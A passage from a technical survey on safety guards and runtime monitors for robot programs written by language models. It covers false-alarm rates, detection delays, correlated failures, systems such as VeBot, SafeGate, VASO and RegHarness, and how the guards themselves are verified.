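The first row shows that false alarms rarely made a run fail. A simpler guard, which stopped the arm whenever images were old or repeated, did equally well without disturbances but completed no tasks when images arrived late, because it never let the arm move for long. However, Yu and colleagues designed the monitor and the disturbances together, and the monitor has specific repairs for these kinds of fault. The tests don't show how it would handle a dirty lens or a camera knocked out of place.

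### False alarms over a whole run

A monitor that checks often has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it makes ten checks per second, or 200 in a 20-second run, and raises a false alarm in 1% of them. If the checks are independent, a sound run has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing them all, so the monitor stops about 87% of sound runs. To stop only 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900 checks.

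In practice, false alarms cluster, as perception errors do, so the monitor stops fewer runs than this. Sentinel avoids the problem by calibrating STAC on whole runs, as in the pouring experiment. STAC's score only grows during a run, so the final value is the highest, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the final values from successful runs. The thesis proves that such a threshold limits false alarms over the whole run if new runs resemble those used for calibration. But the chair task had only ten calibration runs, and even a threshold set at the highest of their scores can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most one in 11, or about 9%.

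A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In the test of Progress Probes, half of the runs failed. At the end of a run, the monitor had caught 64% of the failures and stopped 5% of the successes, so about 93% of its alarms were right. Now suppose the skill fails only once in 50 runs:

| Out of 1,000 runs | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 13 |
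| Successful | 980 | 49 |

Only about one alarm in five is now correct, so an operator who walks over to the robot for each alarm may start to ignore them. The share of correct alarms falls further as the skill improves, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

Stricter alarm thresholds reduce false alarms but delay correct ones, and published accuracy figures can hide this trade-off. Park and colleagues propose a detector that learns from labelled successes and failures. They train it to give each failed run a higher peak suspicion score than the successful runs. On new tasks with a real arm, it reached a balanced accuracy of 91% in one group and 97% in another. But in all their experiments, they averaged results over thresholds that permit false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. Few owners would accept a robot that stops that often for no reason.

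### When an alarm comes too late

As in the stopping calculation, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs one more metre to stop for every second its monitor takes to trigger the brakes. The checks in *VLA-FAIL* take one to three milliseconds per plan, which adds a few millimetres. A vision-language model that Park and colleagues ran on a graphics card took 2.3 seconds per step, so the robot would travel 2.3 metres before the answer arrived. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply in the Sentinel experiments, or 14 metres of travel. Faster models reduce these delays, but they still need to watch the robot for a while before they can detect a lack of progress.

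The thesis argues that this is acceptable because only erratic behaviour needs a quick response, while the response to a robot that makes no progress can wait. That is true of an arm that has stalled above a table, but it is less convincing for an arm that smoothly tilts a full bottle, because the plans look steady and the water spills before anyone could judge the lack of progress.

Average detection times are also hard to compare because the thesis measures them from the start of the run rather than from the moment of failure. An alarm at 9.6 seconds comes 0.6 seconds after the failure if the chair got stuck at nine seconds, but 7.6 seconds after it if the chair got stuck at two. None of these studies measures the share of failures that the monitor catches while the fallback can still prevent harm, which is what matters for safety.

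A late alarm can still be useful for the program's logic. If it arrives before line 10 of the running example, the robot can retry the grasp instead of announcing that it has the mug.

### When the component and its monitor fail together

Suppose a detector misses a person once in 1,000 cases, and a second check misses one once in 100. If the misses are independent, both fail once in 100,000 cases. But if the second check fails in half of the cases where the detector does, both fail once in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. Testing each one separately can't distinguish these situations, because the second check's overall miss rate is one in 100 in both. Engineers have to test the second check on images where the detector missed a person. Finding 100 of them takes about 100,000 labelled images.

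Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program independently and compared the outputs. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that the teams' mistakes were correlated, and Eckhardt and Lee explained why. Some inputs are hard for everyone. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the probabilities that the two versions fail on a given input, then

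P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose 10% of images are dark, and each of two detectors misses the person in 10% of the dark images and never in the others. Each detector then misses the person in 1% of all images. Both miss the person in the same image 0.1% of the time, ten times the rate expected if their misses were independent, even though neither detector influences the other.

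Current vision models show the same pattern. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examines, among other tasks, clicks, where a model has to return a point in an image. When a model was wrong, a second call to the same model returned the same wrong point in 64% to 83% of cases. A different model did so less often, but still frequently:

| Model that made the error | Same model repeats it | A different model repeats it |
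|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |

In one analysis, an alarm based on two calls to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of the model's 23 errors, while an alarm based on a second model caught 14. A generated program therefore gains little from calling the same network twice. It gains more from calling a different network, but that is still far from an independent check.

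Shared failures become more common as the input gets worse. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured the overlap in failures for each pair of 14 models, defined as the number of examples that both failed divided by the number that at least one failed. The overlap rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to between 0.42 and 0.49 under the strongest corruptions, and the number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to more than 100. Overlap also grows when models simply fail more often, so the increase doesn't prove that their errors became more correlated. Two independent models that each fail 60% of the time have an overlap of 0.43. Either way, a robot's second model is least reliable in the bad conditions where a check on the first is most needed.

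Engineers who combine several object detectors can measure how much their errors overlap. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines the coverage of error as 1 minus the average share of an image's detections on which all the detectors make the same mistake. If they all make the same mistake on one detection in four in half of the images, and share no mistakes in the rest, the coverage is 87.5%. No combination of these detectors could do better, because reaching 87.5% requires the program to always pick a detector that is right.

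Two checks can also share a fault in ordinary code. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a program for satellite catalogues whose two supposedly separate verification paths imported the same set of definitions, so both missed an error in them. This is a single case, but the same thing could easily happen in a robot's program. If the camera network and the laser both convert their readings with the same faulty function, their distances will agree but be wrong.

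Correlated errors do harm here, but they made the program in the earlier ten-call calculation more likely to succeed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that both can be true because a chain of steps fails if any step fails, while a redundant pair fails only if both checks fail.

Several of the monitors above share internal values or sensors with the component they watch. The Mahalanobis score and the progress probe both use the policy's internal values. If the network's early layers blur a person in a dark coat into the background, the later features may look like those of an empty corridor, so their distance from the training data stays small. Seligmann and colleagues show failures in which the features remained close to the training data. A video judge has its own network but usually uses the same camera as the policy. A laser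 scanner or a force sensor in the gripper uses neither the policy's network nor its camera, but it still depends on the same power supply, computer and conversion code.

### Failures that leave no trace in the data

If the monitor's data follow the same distribution in a sound situation and a dangerous one, it raises an alarm equally often in both, whatever its threshold or training. A monitor that stops 5% of sound runs then catches only 5% of these failures. The camera-only guard in the pouring experiment came close to this limit because it could hardly distinguish a full opaque bottle from an empty one.

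The person behind the pillar belongs in this group if the robot's only sensor is a camera that can't see round it. So does a camera that freezes while the robot and its surroundings are still, at least if the old images carry new timestamps. The joint sensors show no movement, and a live image would look the same as the frozen one. The monitor can detect the fault only once the arm starts to move, which may be too late if the robot is waiting for someone to walk past.

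Other failures leave evidence that a particular monitor doesn't use. When a robot confidently picks up a bowl instead of the mug, the instruction and the image together show the mistake. But the robot's plans are steady and the features may be ordinary, so the monitor in *VLA-FAIL* can miss it, as the paper acknowledges. A judge that compares the object with the instruction is more likely to catch it. *VLA-FAIL* also states that its monitor offers no formal guarantee and that robots working near people can't rely on it alone.

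A better score doesn't help when a pillar hides a person. The robot needs different data, such as images from a second camera on the far wall, or it can move to where it can see behind the pillar. Without either, the program has to assume that somebody is about to step out from behind every pillar and make the robot drive past slowly enough to stop.

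## How do guards get into generated code?

A hand-written robot program contains the checks its programmer thought of. In a generated program, the language model may write the checks along with the rest of the code, people may write them in advance, or a separate tool may test the program and send it back for changes. These routes differ in who writes each check, when it runs and what data it reads.

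### Conditions that a model writes

In the oldest approach, the language model writes the checks itself. *ProgPrompt* (2022) had the model put assertions between the actions of a plan. An assertion is a line that tests a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. For example, before a robot grabs some salmon, the plan asserts that the robot is close to the salmon, and the robot tries to recover if it is not. In the running example, the model might add `assert close_to("mug")` above line 8.

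The model can also leave out a guard, in which case the instruction runs unchecked. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that model-written assertions often left out checks for critical instructions.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, had a vision-language model write more precise checks that run while the robot moves. In one of their examples, a robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it to the stove without losing the lobster:

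1. GPT-4o divides the task into steps and lists the constraints for each in words, such as keeping the pan level.
2. A segmentation network marks the relevant parts of the objects in two camera views. Conventional code uses the depth images to reduce each part to a few points in space.
3. GPT-4o receives the images with the points numbered, and writes a short program that calculates from their positions whether the constraint holds.
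4. A tracking network follows the points as the robot moves, and the program runs on each new set of positions. If it returns false, the robot stops and GPT-4o plans again, using the reason that the program gives.

Three points *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ on the pan are enough to calculate its tilt:

*n* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*p*₃ − *p*₁), tilt = arccos(|*n*_z| / ‖*n*‖)

Here *n* is a vector perpendicular to the pan's surface, and *n*_z is its vertical component. The check fails if the tilt exceeds 15 degrees. GPT-4o writes the program only once per step, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a large model to process each image.

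In a simulated stacking task where the robot had a 30% chance of dropping its block at each step, the control policy alone succeeded in 22% of runs. A monitor that repeatedly queried a vision-language model about the image raised this to 77%, and Code-as-Monitor raised it to 88%. The difference between the two monitors was larger where small angles mattered. In 40 attempts to pour tea, most with a disturbance that tilted or levelled the teapot, the robot succeeded 16 times with Code-as-Monitor and never with the other monitor.

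These figures measure completed tasks. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often the monitor raised false alarms or missed failures. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, points out that the system tests whether each generated check runs but not whether it matches what the task requires. For example, if GPT-4o writes a check that lets a full bowl of soup tilt up to 15 degrees, but the soup spills at five, it can spill even though the check runs without errors.

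### Conditions that people write

People can instead attach a condition to each command that the robot offers, so the language model can't leave the condition out. Nie and colleagues' VeBot does this with a small programming language for robots, whose commands include `goto`, `forward` and `grasp`. A compiler first rejects faulty code, such as a `goto` that lacks a coordinate or comes before the mapping software has started.

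A second check runs just before the robot carries out each part of the program. It compares every command with the latest laser map and the list of detected objects. The command `forward 3` needs three metres of free space, and `grasp "bottle"` needs a bottle within the arm's reach. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the check can't confirm that the robot can get there. The system then sends the robot to the nearest point known to be reachable, updates the map and checks again. Likewise, if a branch depends on what the camera will find, the robot first runs the part of the program that has passed the check.

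In 35 simulated tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models, while programs with *ProgPrompt*'s assertions reached at most 57%. On a real robot, VeBot completed 12 to 14 of 15 tasks, depending on the model, while programs with assertions completed at most eight. However, the models wrote VeBot's programs in its simple language and the others in Python, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. A program counted as successful if it ran without errors or failures such as collisions, after up to five repairs. Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes in the surroundings to future work, so VeBot doesn't account for a person who steps into the robot's path after a check has passed.

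VeBot checks whether the robot can carry out a command, but not whether the request itself is dangerous. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, begins with the user's request:

1. A language model lists the hazards, first from the request alone, then with a description of the surroundings, and finally with what is known about the user. It considers physical, psychological and operational hazards as well as later consequences, such as an object left where somebody may trip. It also lists missing information.
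2. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, and fills in the objects concerned.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. The gate rejects a request with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person. It defers to the user if critical information is missing or a hazard matches no template. Otherwise it accepts the request.
4. For an accepted request, the templates supply a contract with three parts. Invariants must hold at all times, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never become true.
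5. A planner writes the plan. The system predicts the state after each action, including what the robot is holding and how far away people are, and checks these states against the contract. It uses Z3, an SMT solver.
6. During the run, a monitor tests the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. A violation halts the robot for good, because the monitor then rejects every further action.

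For the mug errand, a contract might contain an invariant that the robot never exceeds 1 m/s, a guard that nobody is within the arm's reach when `grasp` starts, and an abort condition that triggers if a person touches the arm.

Obi and colleagues tested steps 1 to 3 on a benchmark of 230 requests, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones:

| Gate | Safe requests accepted | Unsafe requests accepted |
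|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

SafeGate also ran on GPT-4o, so its fixed rules and templates explain why it accepted many more safe requests than GPT-4o did alone. No errors in 100 unsafe requests means that the true error rate for similar requests is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The comparison with RoboGuard is less fair. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RoboGuard turns safety rules into logical formulas and builds a controller that reconciles the robot's plan with them. The test ends before there is a plan, so it doesn't measure how well this works.

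SafeGate also did worse on the remaining requests, which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone asked on 91.3%. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate can resolve some ambiguous requests by reasoning, but in the benchmark the correct response to these requests is to ask.

The evidence for the runtime monitor is much weaker. SafeGate blocked every request in 30 simulated scenarios, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same. The trials on a real robot did use the monitor, but Obi and colleagues report them only qualitatively, without counts of violations caught or missed. The monitor also checks its conditions only before and after each action, so if driving to the shelf is a single ten-second action, somebody can walk in front of the robot between checks. A permanent halt can also be dangerous, as when the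 arm is holding a hot pan over somebody's hand.

Writing a library of templates takes work, but many workplaces already have safety rules in ordinary language. *LabGuard* (2026) translates such rules for laboratories into typed specifications and compiles them into runtime guards. It has been tested only in simulation, without the sensor noise and calibration errors of a real laboratory.

### Looking again before acting

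When a check fails because information is missing, the program can look for that information instead of ending the task. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether a drawer is locked can try the handle before it plans to put something inside. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NESYRO, a system that generates such probing actions when it lacks information.

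NESYRO first has a language model write a specification of the task and a program to carry it out, and Z3 checks the program against the specification. Because the same model writes both, a misunderstood instruction can appear in both and pass. The system then examines the program one skill at a time and calculates

confidence = language-model score × planner result.

The first factor is a score based on the probability that a small language model assigns to the skill's code, given the instruction, the current observations and examples from similar situations. For the second, a conventional planner uses each skill's listed preconditions and effects to search for a sequence of actions that includes the skill. This factor is 1 if the planner finds such a sequence and 0 if it doesn't.

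Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A language-model score of 0.8 multiplied by a planner result of 1 gives 0.8, so the system moves on to the next skill. A score of 0.95 and a result of 0 give 0, so a planner result of 0 blocks a skill however high its language-model score is. A low language-model score can also block a skill when the planner result is 1, since 0.3 × 1 is 0.3, which is below the threshold.

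If the confidence is below the threshold, NESYRO writes a short program to gather the missing information, for example by moving the robot's camera, testing a drawer or switching on a light. This program has to pass the same checks before it runs, and may first need another information-gathering program of its own. NESYRO then rewrites only the code for the skill in question and recalculates the confidence.

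Ahn and colleagues tested it on a real arm, with part of the necessary information missing at the start:

| System | Tasks completed | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 53 |
| Code as Policies with CodeSift, a code checker | 10.6% | 29 |
| NESYRO | 57.5% | 7 |
| NESYRO with all information from the start | 68.8% | 6 |

Probing therefore recovered most of the performance lost to missing information. It couldn't make up for poor control of the arm. In tasks that required pressing a light switch, NESYRO succeeded only 20% of the time even with complete information. In simulation, success fell from 61.9% to 44.3% without the planner and to 37.1% without the language-model score.

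The planner's yes or no depends on the facts it receives. If perception reports that the drawer is unlocked, the planner treats this as certain, and the product has no factor for the chance that perception is wrong. Ahn and colleagues name two limitations, the binary result and the need to define the skills and their effects in advance. They propose planners that work with probabilities.

### From a counterexample to a revised skill

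A planner looks for one sequence of actions that works, whereas a model checker examines every sequence that a model of the program allows and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses these counterexamples to improve a skill that the robot will reuse. In this system, a skill is a text document containing general safety rules, a rule for that skill, a template for programs that use it, and a labelling function.

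The labelling function is the code that turns sensor readings, network outputs and commands into the true-or-false statements that the rules contain. One rule for their wheeled robot is

G(person observed → X stop),

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The labelling function decides whether "person observed" and "stop" are true at each moment.

The wheeled robot had to drive forward five metres and turn left. The first version of the skill contained a rule that made the robot move forward when it saw a person, which contradicted the safety rule. The system checks for such contradictions before it generates any programs, so it sent the rule back to the language model, which corrected it.

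The next problem was in the template. In simplified form, it read:

```python
while True:
    if person_or_obstacle():
        break
    forward()
stop()
```

This obeys the safety rule. But the skill also had the rule F(path clear) → F(not stopped), where F means "at some point", so if the path is ever clear, the robot must move at some point. If somebody is standing in front of the robot when the program starts, the program leaves the loop at once, stops, and never checks the path again. The robot then stays where it is even after the person walks away and the path is clear.

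The model checker found that the program broke this rule. The system turned the result into a short message for the language model, which revised the template. A second model then wrote a new program from it for the next check. After ten rounds, the template read:

```python
while True:
    if person_or_obstacle():
        stop()
    else:
        forward()
```

The robot now waits and then drives on. Since the correction is in the skill, it also applies to later programs that use that skill. Yang and colleagues tested four finished skills on new instructions, and the resulting programs satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules, depending on the skill.

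They report 97.2% compliance across two robots, the wheeled one and a drone, though one passage gives 96.6%. The best competing method, which retrained the language model, reached 93.5%. Compliance is the average share of rules that a program satisfies. If each program has five rules, 97.2% could mean that 14 programs in 100 each break one rule. A guard would still have to reject those programs before they run.

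Yang and colleagues state that a program's guarantee holds only if its labelling function is correct, even when the program passes every check. A language model writes that function, and nothing in the system verifies it.

### When does a step count as finished?

Lines 8 and 9 of the running example accept the skill's own report that the grasp succeeded. A guard can require other evidence before the program continues. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a guard around RATs, an existing team of language-model agents that writes and revises robot programs.

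RegHarness tests a program one step at a time in simulation. It resets the scene, replays the steps it has already accepted and runs the new one. A verifier judges whether the step worked. A second agent, the auditor, examines the code, its output and two camera images and recommends what to do. A controller with six fixed rules accepts the step only if the verifier passes it and the auditor agrees. Otherwise the agents try again, make a new plan or give up.

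The rule against accepting unverified steps matters because RATs already had a similar mode without that rule. When a step had failed four times, the mode accepted it anyway so that the plan could continue, and such steps made up 46% of those it accepted.

RegHarness also has a check that doesn't use a language model. It fails a step if the robot should be holding something but the gripper reads as almost fully closed. In one trial this caught an empty grasp that the verifier had passed. But a thin object also leaves the gripper nearly closed, and in three failed trials the check rejected a grasp that had lifted a bowl.

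Further checks enter the code between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the logs of failed trials and writes corrections to the skills and rules, each behind a switch that is off by default. The new code must match the old version byte for byte when the switch is off and pass tests when it is on. The researchers then decide whether to use each change, and in one round they enabled 41 of 55 proposals.

The team ran 180 trials on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated manipulation benchmark:

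| Configuration | Successes in 180 trials |
|---|---|
| RATs | 71 |
| RATs, one step at a time, unverified steps accepted | 46 |
| RATs with RegHarness's control of each run | 105 |
| RATs with the improved skills | 135 |
| RegHarness, with both | 158 |

The improved skills therefore helped more than the control of each run. A third of the trials started from positions the team had used while developing the system, so the gain from the skills may be somewhat overstated. On a real arm, where software can't reset the scene, RegHarness succeeded in 28 of 45 trials and RATs in 21, a difference that could be due to chance. The auditor and the verifier run on the same language model as the agent that writes the code, so they may share its mistakes. Still, the auditor held back 135 of the 3,400 steps the verifier passed.

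In the Physical Coding system of Gao and colleagues, a check can return five verdicts: pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked and safety stop. With only pass and fail, a check would have to return one of them even when the gripper is hidden from the camera. "Insufficient evidence" makes the robot look again. The system also records which call produced each observation and when, so a check can reject an image taken before the grasp.

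The program has to handle such verdicts correctly. Suppose a function `check` returns them as text, and a language model writes `if check("holding mug"):` on line 9. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the robot would announce that it has the mug even if the verdict were "fail". The line has to compare the verdict with "pass".

In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to put a kebab and some bread in an oven and close the door. A learned policy alone sometimes closed the door with one of them still outside, and it succeeded in 17 of 100 trials. When a program checked that both were inside before letting the door close, the same policy succeeded in 48. The program also tracked progress and could interrupt the policy, so the check may not explain the whole gain. Across 50 household tasks, success rose less, from 56.6% to 61.1%. Codex, a general coding agent that used the same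 policy, reached 59.5%.

### When the labelling function is wrong

All these systems translate measurements into statements such as "the path is clear" or "the robot is holding the mug", whether or not they use the term "labelling function". The table compares them:

| System | Who writes the conditions | When the check runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProgPrompt* | Language model | Before an action | The robot's perception functions |
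| Code-as-Monitor | Vision-language model | During movement | Points tracked in camera and depth images |
| VeBot | People, for each command | Before each command | Laser map and detected objects |
| SafeGate | People, in templates matched to hazards that a model finds | Before the plan runs, then around each action | Predicted states, then the observed scene |
| NESYRO | A model for the task, people for the skills | Before each skill | Statements such as "drawer locked" |
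| VASO | People for general rules, a model for the rest | Before the program runs | Labels for each command and observation |
| RegHarness | People and a coding agent | After each step | Images, program output and gripper reading |
| Physical Coding | Language model | After each call to a tool | Images, depth, joint readings and tool results |

A guard can be logically correct and still let the robot hit somebody. Suppose the rule for the running example is that whenever a person is near, the next command must be `stop()`. The labelling function reads:

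```python
def person_near():
    return nearest_person(camera()) < STOP_DISTANCE
```

A model checker can prove that lines 3 to 7 obey this rule, because the program stops whenever the function returns true. Now suppose somebody in a dark coat is standing two metres ahead. The network misses them and returns the distance to another person, four metres further down the corridor. The robot drives at 1 m/s:

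| Time | True distance | Estimate | `person_near()` | Command | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 6.0 m | False | Drive | Satisfied |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | False | Drive | Satisfied |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 m | 4.5 m | False | Drive | Satisfied |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | 4.0 m | False | Drive | Satisfied |

The robot hits the person without breaking the rule, because the rule requires a stop only when the label is true, and here `person_near()` returned false. The proof that the robot follows the rule is correct, but it doesn't establish that the label is accurate. A runtime monitor that reads the same label reports no violation, and the log shows no fault. Adding a plan check, an invariant and an abort condition would give no more protection if they all called `person_near()`.

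VASO's wheeled robot has this weakness. Its function for "people observed" returns whatever the object detector YOLO reports. The safety rule therefore makes the robot stop when YOLO detects a person, but a person YOLO misses won't trigger it.

The labelling function's own code can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues give an example from the drone, which must not fly faster than 1 m/s. A faulty function calculated the speed from the northward and eastward parts of the velocity and left out the vertical part. For a command of (0.8, 0.6, −0.5), it returned

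√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0,

and the command passed. The true speed was √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 m/s.

Another function in the same appendix seems to have a similar error. It calculates the drone's altitude by summing the third component of the velocity, which is positive when the drone descends. As printed, it would give an altitude of −10 metres after a 10-metre climb, so no climb could break the altitude limit. The model checker did catch a climb that reached the limit, so the code that ran probably differed from the printed version.

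Other errors are harder to notice because the code looks reasonable. The wheeled robot's `speed()` function returns the speed the program last requested, so a speed-limit check still passes when the robot rolls too fast down a ramp. Or the program might query the detector for "people" when the detector's label is "person". The result could then always be false, depending on how the software handles unknown labels.

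When Yang and colleagues replaced the generated labelling functions with handwritten ones, the final compliance score changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that serious coding errors were rare in their tests. But a handwritten function that calls the same detector misses the same people, so the comparison doesn't measure the detector's errors. Tests and proofs of the guard's code don't measure them either.

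*GARV* (2026), a system that checks high-level robot plans, makes part of this translation explicit. Its inputs include a map of possible routes and the relationship between actions and the events in its safety rules. It returns either a route that breaks a rule or a certificate that is valid only for the model those inputs define. Engineers can inspect the translation separately, but they still have to find out whether it is accurate.

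Programmers can also choose the label so that missing data stops the robot, as an "unknown" reading would. For example, `path_clear()` could return true only if the image is recent and bright enough and shows an unobstructed floor. The robot could still keep driving if the network misclassified a dark coat as floor.

The guard needs different data to catch that error. The `guarded_drive` function from the discussion of Simplex reads a laser scanner, which would measure the distance to the person in the dark coat regardless of what the camera network returned. At 1 m/s, the function brakes once an obstacle is closer than 0.35 metres, which leaves enough room to stop for somebody standing still.

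Many other labels have no such substitute. Of RegHarness's 40 failures in a larger set of 300 trials, 16 came from choosing the wrong object or the wrong part of one. A laser can measure the distance to a bowl as accurately as to a mug, and a force sensor registers a firm grip on either, so a guard for `grasp("mug")` still needs a camera network unless the mug carries a printed marker or a radio tag.

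## How are the guards themselves checked?

A guard consists of a condition and the code that enforces it, and either can be wrong. Line 4 of the running example should stop the robot when somebody is within 1.5 metres. Engineers need to know whether the code stops the robot whenever `d` is below 1.5, whether 1.5 metres is the right limit, and whether the real robot then stops in time. A proof can answer only the first question. Even if the code enforces the limit correctly, the robot may still hit somebody who walks towards it, because the limit would then need to be 1.67 metres.

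### Does every risky call pass through the guard?

A guard is useless if the program can command the motors without passing its check. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can detect this. The tool builds a graph with a node for each line and an arrow to every line that may run next, then deletes the arrow the program follows when the check passes. If the graph still has a path from the start of the program to the motor command, that path is unguarded.

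In the running example, the tool deletes the arrow from line 4 to line 7. No other path leads to `drive_towards` in line 7, so the call is guarded. But the program can still go from line 2 to `grasp` in line 8, so the tool reports that the arm moves without a check for people.

This test does not check how old the data is. If line 3 were above the loop, every path to line 7 would still pass through line 4, but the robot would compare the same distance reading each time. To catch that error, the tool can delete line 3 and look for a path from one drive command to the next. Such a path exists in the faulty version but not in the program as printed.

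Python also lets a program hide a call, for example by giving `drive_towards` a second name or by building the command as text and running it with `exec`. An audit can reject programs that use such features. It is safer to run the motor driver in a separate process that accepts commands only from the guard.

### Proofs for all inputs

An SMT solver can prove a property of the guard's arithmetic for all inputs by searching for values that break it and finding none.

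The `guarded_drive` function from the discussion of Simplex brakes if *s* − 0.1 × top < top²/4. Here *s* is the distance to the obstacle, and "top" is the larger of the requested speed and the wheels' present speed. The property is that after another 0.1 seconds at any speed *u* up to top, the robot can still stop:

*s* − 0.1*u* ≥ *u*²/4

The solver finds no values that pass the check and break the property, because 0.1*u* and *u*²/4 are both largest when *u* equals top.

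If a language model simplifies the function to use only the requested speed, the solver can return a counterexample with a requested speed of 0.2 m/s, a present speed of 1 m/s and an obstacle 0.3 metres away. The check passes because 0.3 − 0.02 is greater than 0.01. But if the robot hasn't slowed down yet, a tenth of a second later it will be 0.2 metres from the obstacle and need 0.25 metres to stop.

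Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied several kinds of check to programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The programs controlled a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It receives ten numbers, such as the slab's temperature and the force on the rollers, and calls no neural network. The audit of the best program had 65 checks:

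| Kind of check | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and security of the code | 29 | 27 passed, 2 warnings |
| Ranges of the outputs, by interval arithmetic | 9 | 8 passed, 1 warning |
| Proof with the solver Z3 | 10 | 3 proved, 7 left to testing |
| Tests on 200 random inputs and 7 special cases | 17 | 17 passed |

The paper counts 62 passes, three warnings and no errors. Seven of the passes are properties that Z3 could not handle because the program used array operations and helper functions that the translator couldn't translate. The three proved properties are that the program never makes the slab thinner than its target, never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass and never requests a negative reduction.

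Z3 proved these three properties for all 174 programs in the study. The proofs rely on an action mask and show that every reduction the mask permits obeys the limits. The simulator also enforces the mask before each pass. The result is therefore better evidence for the mask than for the code that Gemini wrote.

### When the proof tool is wrong

Running the audit on all 174 programs also exposed five faults in the audit tool. One was that when the tool couldn't translate a new value for a variable, it kept the old one. It therefore treated the best program's reduction as always zero, and falsely proved that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. In fact, the program removed 2.0 millimetres from a slab 7.00 millimetres thick and only 0.7 millimetres from one 7.05 millimetres thick. The tool had produced the same false proof for 63 programs. None of the 207 test inputs revealed the violation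 in the best program either.

Another check compared a fixed formula with itself, so it "proved" its property for all 174 programs. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the check, the proof succeeded for 98. The tool can also raise false alarms. Because its test masks differed from the simulator's, 22 sound programs appeared to break the rules.

The corrected translator discards any value it can't track and leaves the property to be checked by testing. Engineers can check the tool for false proofs by running it on programs with known faults. If it proves one of them correct, the tool has a bug.

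### Does the robot still match the proved model?

The proof about `guarded_drive` applies to a robot that brakes at 2 m/s². ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives a runtime monitor from a proved model to check whether the real machine still fits it:

1. Engineers model the controller and the machine's motion, and prove that the model never reaches an unsafe state.
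2. ModelPlex writes a logical formula which states that the model permits a move from one measured state to the next.
3. It uses proof rules to turn the formula into ordinary arithmetic that a computer can evaluate in every control cycle.
4. If a pair of measurements breaks the resulting condition, the fallback takes over.

Step 3 is itself a proof, so whenever the arithmetic condition holds, the model permits the measured move and the safety proof covers it. ModelPlex can also derive a condition on the controller's command, and the monitor checks that condition before the command reaches the motors.

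For the braking robot, the condition is that the speed falls by at least 0.2 m/s in every 0.1 seconds of braking until the robot stops. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the speed falls only from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm comes too late if the robot started braking 0.28 metres from a door, because it is now about 0.19 metres away and needs 0.41 metres to stop. A short braking test at the start of the corridor would have raised the same alarm while there was still room to stop.

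The monitor also relies on its measurements. When the network missed the person in the dark coat, its distance estimate fell from 6.0 metres to 5.0 and then 4.5 as the robot drove at 1 m/s. The distance to somebody standing still would change in the same way, so the measurements fit the model and the monitor raised no alarm.

### Guards that never fire or always fire

A guard's condition can be so wrong that the guard always blocks the action or never does. A solver can test for this by searching for a permitted input that makes the guard block the action and for another that lets it proceed. If either search finds nothing, the condition is faulty. For example, suppose a language model assumes distances are in centimetres and writes a guard that stops the robot when `d < 150`, but the network returns metres and the camera sees no further than 20 metres. Every possible distance is below 150,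 so the robot never moves. VASO checks for a related fault, contradictory rules, before any program exists.

The opposite mistake passes this test. If the network returns centimetres and the program contains `d < 1.5`, the guard can fire, but only when somebody is within 1.5 centimetres. Engineers also need to count how often the guard fires in recorded runs. If it never fired in 200 runs in which somebody stood in front of the robot, something is wrong, even if the solver showed that it can fire.

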